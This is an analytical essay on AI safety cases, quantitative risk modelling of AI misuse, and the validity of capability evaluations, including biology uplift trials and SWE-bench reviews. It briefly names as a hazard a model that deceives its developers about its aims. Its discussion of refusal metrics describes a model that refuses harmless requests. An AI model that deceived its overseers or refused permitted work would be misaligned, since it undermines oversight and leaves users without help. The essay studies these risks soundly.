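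Under the template, developers handle the long list by first testing the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If a model can't help with a basic attack, it probably can't help with an advanced one, so the developer can skip most of the 140. This works when the harder attacks include the step at which the model failed. For example, if the basic attack needs a short program that tries common passwords, and the model can't write programs that run, the model will also fail at any advanced attack that depends on writing programs.

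Failing at an easy attack doesn't show that a model will fail at a harder one if the harder attack doesn't depend on the failed step. Most people would find it easier to telephone a hospital's help desk and talk someone into resetting a password than to find an unknown flaw in the hospital's remote-access software. A model that is clumsy on the telephone but excellent at reading code would fail at the password reset and still find the flaw. The developer therefore has to rank attacks by how easy they are for an attacker who has the model, which requires trying some of the attacks that look hard. Similarly, if only specialists can follow the model's advice, a trial with novices will show no uplift, even though the model saves specialists weeks of work.

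Even when a list of risks is complete and each risk on it is acceptable, the combined risk can still be too high. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1% chance of a major disaster each year, and the chances of a cyber disaster, a weapons disaster and a loss of control are each 0.6%. Each is within the limit, but if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1.8%. The developer could avoid this by dividing the limit equally among the three risks in advance, so that each has to stay below about 0.33%.

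Goemans and colleagues include this condition in the side-claim about types of risk at the top of the template. But when they describe how to split cyber risk into risk models, they assume in a footnote that acceptable risks remain acceptable together. Every attack is either conventional or novel, so the two parts cover all attacks, but that doesn't show that the combined risk is acceptable whenever each part's risk is. Because "acceptable" isn't defined numerically, a reviewer can't add up the risks. Goemans and colleagues have good reasons for avoiding false precision, but a developer who follows their approach can't check the total without a numerical risk model.

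### Sub-claims that must all hold, and separate lines of argument

Nearly all the splits in the template are joint, which means that the claim above fails if any one sub-claim fails. In the arrangements for novel attacks, for example, even monitoring that spots an attack within minutes is of little use if nobody can take the system offline, and an emergency protocol depends on someone spotting the attack. A joint claim therefore depends on all the evidence under it, even though three boxes of evidence can look like three independent reasons to believe the claim.

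Sub-claims can also provide alternative support for a claim. A developer might argue that its model is safe because it can't help attackers, and also because safeguards would stop it from helping them. Either argument might be enough by itself, so if a new test refutes the first, the second could still justify the release, provided it doesn't depend on the first. If the developer had set its monitoring to ignore most hacking requests because it believed the model was bad at hacking, the same test would undermine both arguments.

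Bloomfield and Rushby treat joint support as the normal form but also allow alternatives, which they find useful in refutations. A critic can defeat a claim that rests on five joint sub-claims by refuting any one of them.

The two sets of hacking tasks show why writers should state which kind of support they mean. According to Goemans and colleagues, the tasks are adequate if a failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. This could mean that the model must score low on both sets or that a low score on one is enough. The first reading is safer. The second has some support, because an attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and a model that can do only one of these can't complete the attack alone. But the attacker doesn't have to get both from the model. Lists of known flaws are public, and a non-expert who picks one from a list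 needs help only with exploiting it.

### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI go wrong before anyone starts to split a claim. AI researchers often justify using safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this comparison gives no reason to trust AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries rely on.

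The omission that concerns them most is the work engineers do before the final tests. In established practice, engineers identify hazards, remove those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. Under a British principle known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", they continue until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An authorized person then accepts the remaining risk, and the safety case records all of this. The cyber template covers whether a finished model is below a threshold, but not whether the developer could have made it less dangerous during training at a reasonable cost.

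They also object to how AI researchers divide safety cases. Researchers at AISI, for example, have suggested a separate "pretraining safety case", but Feakins and colleagues reply that the stages of development are too closely connected for this. The developer's choice of training data affects what the finished model knows, and so what its safeguards have to stop. Their own diagram puts the stages into one argument, with the top-level goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazards: a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they set out controls for development, deployment and post-deployment.

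Their complaint about notation is the easiest to answer. They object that the template gives no argument between the claim about novel attacks and its evidence. NASA's description of CAE in its CertWare software makes the argument optional where the connection is straightforward or the audience will understand it. But the missing argument here is far from straightforward. It would have to state that new attacks develop slowly enough for monitoring to catch them and that the developer will act on what the monitoring finds. Goemans and colleagues discuss the reasons to doubt both premises, but they did not write the premises down.

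On the larger complaint, Goemans and colleagues had limited their template to deployment decisions and said that assurance before deployment mattered too. They also write safety cases because an explicit argument helps people see where they disagree, and that reason does not depend on what aircraft engineers do.

Lee and colleagues give the best reply on the substance. Traditional engineers write a specification and build to it, so they can predict much of how a system will behave from its design. AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. However careful the developers were, their design decisions can't establish that the model is unable to hack, so the main evidence for that claim has to come from tests on the finished model. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this, and expect many of their field's quantitative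 methods to work poorly on systems as uncertain as frontier AI.

The reply is much weaker for the claim that a release is acceptable. That claim raises the question of whether the developer could have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and testing the finished model won't settle it. The critics are right here that the early templates leave out something important. But their alternative doesn't solve the problem of completeness. They present their two hazards as examples, and a developer who extended the list would have to defend it in the same way as a list of risk models.

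### Templates that developers can reuse

While the cyber template covers one kind of argument about one kind of risk, Lee and colleagues aim for a set of parts that developers can combine for any AI system. They distinguish three types of claim (assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based), five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The types of argument include comparative arguments, which set the system against a baseline, and normative arguments, which appeal to a standard of what is right. The evidence ranges from tests and expert judgement to formal proofs and data from systems in use.

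Lee and colleagues use this vocabulary to build templates, which lay out the structure of a whole safety case, and patterns, which are smaller pieces of reasoning for recurring problems. The four patterns deal with capabilities that developers discover only through testing, comparisons where nobody knows the correct answer, models that change after approval, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. They apply their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. The second problem arises here because experienced officials can disagree about which bid is best. A department might therefore argue that the system does no worse than its officials, and the pattern would prompt it to justify using them as the baseline.

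The pattern for changing models partly meets the demand for safety cases that last as long as the system does. Lee and colleagues envisage software that updates a safety case after each round of design or testing, a second tool that regulators use to check the case, and a registry that keeps the approved versions. If a supplier changed the model behind the tender system, the department could then trace which claims relied on the old model.

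The framework is less useful for checking completeness. Lee and colleagues intend their categories to overlap, so a developer can't work through them and conclude that nothing is missing, as it could with categories that divide up all the possibilities. A reviewer can use them to see that a claim rests on a comparison and to ask whether the baseline was safe. But finding an attack that is missing from the risk models still requires someone who knows how people attack computer systems.

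## Splitting a harm claim along the steps that lead to harm

Each risk model in the cyber template names an attacker, a method and a target, but the tests under it measure only what the AI system can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk rather than as the risk itself. For harm to follow, someone has to attempt the attack, every step of it has to succeed, the defences have to fail, and the victim has to lose something. A developer that wants to support a claim about harm can split the claim into these steps and look for evidence about each one.

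### The formula for expected harm

When the harm comes from people misusing a model, the split usually takes this form:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product. For an attack with three steps,

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

"Given" means that we count only the attempts that got that far.

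Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are prepared to commit a certain kind of online fraud, and each makes an average of 0.2 attempts a year. That makes 200 attempts a year. The target replies in half of them. One in five of those who reply agrees to pay, and one in ten of those payments gets past the bank's checks. The probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so we would expect two successful frauds a year. At $50,000 each, the expected harm is $100,000 a year.

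Now suppose an AI model makes the fraudsters more convincing, and the share of repliers who agree to pay doubles to 0.4. Successful frauds then double to four a year. Twice as many fraudsters, or twice as many attempts by each, would have had the same effect. Small increases also compound. If AI raised the number of fraudsters, the attempts each makes, the success rate at each of the three steps and the damage per fraud by 20% each, expected harm would nearly triple.

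A test of how persuasively the model writes gives evidence about only one of these factors. If banks tighten their checks so that one payment in twenty gets through, there are two frauds a year again, although the model is as persuasive as before. The formula also shows where the harm could grow most. The reply rate of 0.5 can at most double, but the share of payments that get past the bank could rise tenfold.

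Expected harm is an average, so very different risks can have the same value. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $100 million has an expected harm of $100,000 a year, the same as two ordinary frauds. Someone deciding whether to release a model may care much more about the rare large loss than about the frauds, and may want to know the probability that losses exceed some amount.

### When the steps are linked

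The multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability really is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose a researcher instead measures how well all 1,000 fraudsters do at each step separately, and finds averages of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The product is still 0.01. But suppose that 100 of the fraudsters are good at everything:

| | Target replies | Target agrees to pay | Payment gets through | All three |
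|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 skilled fraudsters | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 900 others | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.037 |

The skilled fraudsters make 20 attempts a year and succeed in almost seven, while the others make 180 and succeed in less than one. Together they commit more than seven successful frauds a year, not two, even though the researcher measured every average correctly. Half of the attempts that reach the bank come from the skilled tenth, so about 30% of those payments get through instead of 10%.

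AI capabilities are linked in a similar way, because a model that is good at one step of an attack is often good at the others. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models still assume their factors are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". Modelling the links takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten.

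Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. An attacker might have two alternative routes, each with a 20% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 36%. If the same defence blocks either both routes or neither, the chance is 20%.

The other factors can depend on each other too. If fraud becomes twice as likely to succeed, it also becomes more profitable, and more people may take it up. A 50% rise in the number of fraudsters would raise the number of successes from four a year to six.

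### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators made one of the first systematic attempts to fill in this formula for AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

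Murray and colleagues began with lists of attackers, targets and methods, which can produce hundreds of combinations. With help from four security experts, they kept scenarios that were common in the past, realistic, likely to benefit from AI and not near-duplicates. The nine scenarios they chose range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two pairs of scenarios are identical except for the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. Choosing scenarios partly by how common they have been favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

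They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data. They generally included an aim only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. For each scenario, they then estimated the risk without AI from published data and had an expert review the figures. To check that such reviews work, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and gave the model to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

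Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, they asked experts to assume it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with full use of that model would be to succeed at a given step.

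An expert might answer 0.2 for the easiest task and 0.4 for the hardest. The answers link benchmark results to probabilities, so a new model's benchmark results give a new risk estimate without more interviews. The experts also estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached took part. Each made estimates alone, discussed them with the others in a workshop, and revised them. For every factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. One scenario required each expert to give 50 such sets of answers per round. It cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

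The team could therefore run a human panel for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying the best guesses would throw away the experts' ranges, and would often give too low a result. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

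mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks the most likely number of fraudsters is 1,000, but that it could be as low as 500 or as high as 6,000. If we treat 500 and 6,000 as the limits, the mean is 1,750. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected number of successful frauds rises from 2 to 3.5 a year.

Murray and colleagues combine the factors using a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible values for expected yearly harm. It shows how uncertain the experts are about the harm, which is different from how confident a reviewer should be in the whole argument.

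Links between the factors also matter here. Suppose the true probability of each of the three steps in the fraud is equally likely to be half the estimate or twice it. If all three are twice the estimate, there are 16 successful frauds a year. The chance of this is one in eight if the errors are independent, but one in two if a single cause, such as the model's general ability, makes all three errors go the same way.

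Murray and colleagues preserve some of the dependence between the estimates for different steps by taking all the values in each draw of the simulation from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about every step therefore stays pessimistic throughout the calculation. But the simulation still treats most of the errors within one expert's estimates as independent.

### What the estimates were

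Access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The team used leading scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimates were higher still if attackers had a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Late-2025 AI increased expected harm the most in amateur phishing. None of the four factors in the formula was consistently the main cause of the increases.

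The scenario with human experts gives a reason to doubt the estimates for the other eight. Claude's probability estimates differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected much larger increases in total harm than Claude did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If Claude was similarly cautious in the other scenarios, most of the published estimates are too low.

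AI appeared to reduce harm in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found another cause. Claude's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges without AI. In the fraud example, the estimate without AI was most likely 1,000 fraudsters, with a range of 500 to 6,000 and a mean of 1,750. Suppose Claude estimated that AI would attract a few more people and answered 1,100, with a range of 900 to 1,300. The most likely number would rise by 100, but the mean would fall by 650, to 1,100. The apparent fall in harm is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders spies.

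Some assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers get past all of an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. A developer could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and would have to if its safety case depended on them. Other choices push the estimates down, such as leaving out entirely new attacks and not modelling rare, enormous losses separately, and nobody knows which errors are larger.

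Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They trust comparisons more, such as which step a defender should worry about. In the small-company scenario, attackers without AI found it harder to gain extra permissions on a machine than to spread through the network, but the order reversed with late-2025 AI. A defender could use that finding even if the estimate of total damage were far off.

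### Asking for the total instead

A later study, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), used panels of language models to estimate cyber risk, which takes minutes rather than months. The models' estimates correlated strongly with benchmark results, at 0.87 to 0.95. In one comparison, the AI panel's estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other. But this also shows how far human panels can disagree, so matching one of them doesn't establish that an estimate is right. Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity when AI models estimate the danger of AI models.

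A simpler approach is to skip the steps and ask experts about the outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities. We can't tell from these figures whether the experts expect more people to try or a larger share of attempts to succeed.

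In a comment on SaferAI's article, a reader called Fabien argued that asking experts directly for the total would probably give better estimates. Experts can then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as more attackers taking up a profitable crime or companies improving their defences after heavy losses. He added that if experts agree on each narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula, and that SaferAI's method hides this disagreement by using a formula SaferAI chose.

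Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each expert may imagine a different attack. He cited older research in which splitting a question improved the estimates. He accepted that this research might not apply here, and that errors in combining the answers might cancel the gain. He would like to use both methods and compare their totals. A large difference would be a reason to look for something missing from the steps.

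### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" risk, and they admit that words leave a lot of room for interpretation. SaferAI objects to this vagueness because a company can reinterpret a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" when the original meaning becomes inconvenient.

Numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Suppose one expert thinks 10% of fraudulent payments get past the bank, another thinks 40% do, and they agree on everything else. The first expects two frauds a year and the second expects eight, and both can see they need better data from banks. If they had called the risk "low" and "significant", they might have argued for a long time without discovering where they disagreed.

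SaferAI's main precedent is a study of nuclear reactors that the US regulator published in 1975. It split accidents into events and estimated the probability of each. Critics attacked the estimates, and the regulator partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such minor events. The regulator later set a limit of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. The comparison with AI is limited because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, while a general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses and its attackers adapt.

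Goemans and colleagues' position depends on two premises. The first is that the link between test results and harm is too weak to support a useful number, even one with a wide range. The tenfold gap between the estimates of SaferAI's human and simulated experts supports this. The second is that people will trust a number too much whatever warnings come with it, which is plausible, but neither side has tested it. Using words instead of a number doesn't remove the underlying problem either. A developer that calls a risk acceptable after a low test score has still judged how likely harm is, and reviewers can't see that judgement.

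To use its numbers to expose disagreement, SaferAI has to assume that experts understand the questions in the same way and that they disagree about the factors rather than the formula. Fabien doubts the second assumption. To use the numbers to show that a system is below a threshold, SaferAI also has to assume that its estimates cover nearly all the ways harm could happen and aren't too low. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound, because they model only a fraction of the possible scenarios.

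A sound lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. If the limit is five frauds a year and one kind of fraud accounts for eight, the total is over the limit. If that kind accounts for only two, the total could still be over the limit because other kinds could add ten. Developers also can't easily check their estimates against real events, since the catastrophes they most want to prevent have not happened.

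For now, the stronger arguments are those of Goemans and colleagues against using a number to approve a release and those of SaferAI for publishing estimates. The two positions are fairly close. SaferAI's own researchers warn against basing decisions on their figures, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accept that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. A developer could publish its estimate for each step, so that critics can dispute it, without using the total to decide whether to release the model.

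## From a test score to a claim about real use

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a virology exam correctly. People want to know whether it would help someone make a dangerous virus. Using the exam score to answer that question means substituting performance on the exam for help with making a virus.

Developers often rely on substitutions like this one. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, question sets that a computer can mark made up about 40% of the biological-risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% of those in OpenAI's and 80% of those in Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI sees good reasons for using them, because anyone can compare the scores across companies and over time, and published sample questions let outsiders see what a model had to do. But a model can answer those questions well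 without being much use to someone working in a laboratory.

### From a response to a decision

People who design exams for humans have worked on this problem for much longer. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that testers had plenty of guidance on how to collect evidence about a test but much less on which evidence to collect. He proposed starting from what testers want a score to mean, then working out what would have to be true for it to mean that. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

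A driving test contains all of them. An examiner watches a learner reverse into a parking space and gives her a mark, which is scoring. The examiner treats her marks as a sign of how she would have done on other routes the test might have used, which is generalisation. The licensing authority treats them as a sign of how she will drive alone at night in the rain, which is extrapolation. The authority then licenses everyone who scores this well, which is the implication. Any of these can fail while the others hold. The examiner may misjudge the parking, the route may have been unusually quiet, the learner may drive carefully only when someone is watching, or the authority may have set the pass mark too low.

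In CAE terms, scoring belongs to evidence incorporation, while generalisation and extrapolation are substitutions, each with its own side-claim.

Scoring can change a result greatly, even though it sounds like the safest of the four. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind gave its model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts alone can produce a jump that large. A model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Which score to use depends on how many attempts are possible in the situation the claim describes. Someone guessing the password to a stolen file can keep trying, but someone trying to deceive a hospital's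 help desk by phone may get only one call before the staff become suspicious.

The marking rule can also be wrong. Many coding benchmarks use tests that a project's programmers wrote to check one repair, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests can be too strict. They may reject a program that solves the problem in a different way. This error matters most to a developer making an inability argument, because it makes the model look weaker than it is.

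How far a score generalises depends on how many tasks there were and how the evaluator chose them. If a model solves three of forty hacking exercises, its success rate is 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 20%. Even that wide interval is valid only if the evaluator drew the forty at random from all the exercises the score is supposed to represent. Often the evaluator takes tasks from a convenient source, and they share some peculiarity. In a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for example, the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle harder numbers.

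More exercises would narrow the interval. With 4,000 exercises and the same success rate, it would run from about 7% to 8%. But if none of the 4,000 includes staff who respond to alarms, the evaluator still doesn't know how the model would do against a network that has them. Extrapolation needs evidence from conditions closer to real use, and collecting it usually costs far more than adding exercises.

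A decision based on a test score also needs an argument. Suppose two models each give a bad answer to 5 of 100 test questions, so both score 95%. One model's bad answers are rude, while the other's explain how to poison someone. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or a fail and ignore severity. It also warns against treating such scores as amounts of harm, since halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

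Developers tend to leave out this part of the argument. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind any safety case that rests on evaluations. They can start with Kane's four inferences, and *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* advises testers to collect evidence on the most questionable assumption first. For dangerous capabilities, that assumption is usually extrapolation.

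### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as personality, which nobody can observe directly to check the test result. Nobody can directly observe "reasoning" or "harmlessness" in AI models either.

A multiple-choice test of "hacking ability" might ask what various security terms mean. A model could do well by knowing the vocabulary, without being able to break into anything. It could also do badly because it gave its answers in the wrong format. In both cases the score would be accurate as a count of correct answers, but the name of the test would be misleading.

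Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles for relevant words, which left 2,189. An AI model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read them and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its creators claimed based on the results.

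Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property to be measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about one in eight took all its tasks from datasets that happened to be available. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest often couldn't tell whether one model had really beaten another. Of all the articles, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is the check needed to extrapolate from test scores to real use.

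Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, though this could be as little as the creators suggesting that their design better captured what users want.

The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers published academic benchmarks, not the tests that developers write for their own dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers often keep those tests private, so outsiders have little means of finding out whether they are better or worse.

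### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to check an extrapolation is to try the real activity, or something close to it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this for laboratory work. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, and the study tested whether the models would help beginners do the experiments.

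From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

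The five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instruction in how to reach it. They had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

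So few people finished that one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups level, and six more would have made AI appear to double the success rate. Hong and colleagues estimate that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

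The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial could still support a claim like the developer's about novices and hospitals, that a model raises the novices' success rate by no more than ten percentage points. The observed difference was about −1 point, with an interval from roughly −10 to 7, all below ten. But a limit in percentage points is easy to meet when hardly anyone succeeds unaided. A model that doubled the success rate from 3% to 6% would be well within the limit, yet if 1,000 people tried, 30 more of them would succeed. Thresholds for rare and serious harms should probably limit the ratio of the success rates with and without the model, as well as the difference.

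Because the main result was uninformative, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The same model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one because they did it after seeing how few people had finished, and because it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. Still, it makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models look unlikely.

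Other results also suggested that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase novices' success at these tasks, but not as evidence that the models gave novices no help.

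A study published in the same month makes AI look far more useful. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

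The figure 4.16 measures accuracy on computer-based tasks and 1.4 measures success at laboratory work, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. But a developer who used the computer tasks as a proxy for laboratory work would have expected a much bigger effect than Hong and colleagues found. The two studies are easier to reconcile as evidence about separate steps in a risk model. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence about the steps a person can do at a desk. Keeping cells alive is a later step that requires skills text may not convey, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

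Some of the loss happens before anyone enters a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The models also contributed to the loss by frequently giving users wrong DNA sequences and reagents. People who used the models more didn't do noticeably better. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks may overstate what AI does for untrained novices, and that their own trial may understate what more practised ones could achieve.

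Even this trial relies on substitutions. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The most obvious problem is that the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. A developer that cites this trial for a new model has to argue that the model is no more helpful than those of mid-2025, which will usually be false.

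### Code that passes the tests

The same kind of gap is easier to measure in software, because the people who would use the work can look at it directly. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer also has to read the patch and agree to merge it into the main code.

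For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, most of which had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to merge a patch.) The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by humans that the projects had merged years earlier. They didn't know who or what had written each patch.

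The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR treats this as noise in the maintainers' judgement and scales the AI results to match, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points. It is large either way, but its size depends a good deal on how one treats reviewers who reject work their own projects once accepted.

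The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches matter as much as the total. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A company that plans to replace programmers should count all of these as failures. An attacker needs a program that works once, even if it is untidy, so an evaluator studying cyberattacks should count only the patches that don't work as failures. The same benchmark score can therefore overstate a model's usefulness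 to the company but be about right for the attacker.

METR also checked for the opposite error, tests that reject good code. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. This is somewhat reassuring about these three projects, but the sample is small, and OpenAI has warned about overly strict tests in similar cases in SWE-bench Verified.

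In both the laboratory and the software projects, AI was less useful than its benchmark scores implied. This could help a developer making an inability argument. If a model scores low even on a test that overstates its ability, its real ability is probably lower still. But scoring errors such as DeepMind's use of single attempts can make a model look weaker than it is, so the developer has to find out whether its own test overstates or understates ability. A developer whose model scores high can't assume that a gap between tests and real use will keep people safe, because users learn and somebody may build better tools around the model.

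### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations based on its own experience of testing models. In it, the company acknowledges that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

Anthropic defines a safety evaluation more narrowly than many people do, as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and of how severe that harm would be. The harm can be one that a user asks for, such as instructions for self-harm, or one that nobody intends, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose. By this definition, a set of hacking exercises isn't a safety evaluation, because it tests a specific capability.

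Much of Anthropic's advice concerns construct validity, as Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Developers often measure safety by how often a model refuses, but a model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score and leave a person in crisis without support. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The first refuses all 200, and the second refuses 95 harmful requests and 3 harmless ones. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would rank the first model higher, even though almost nobody would want to use that model.

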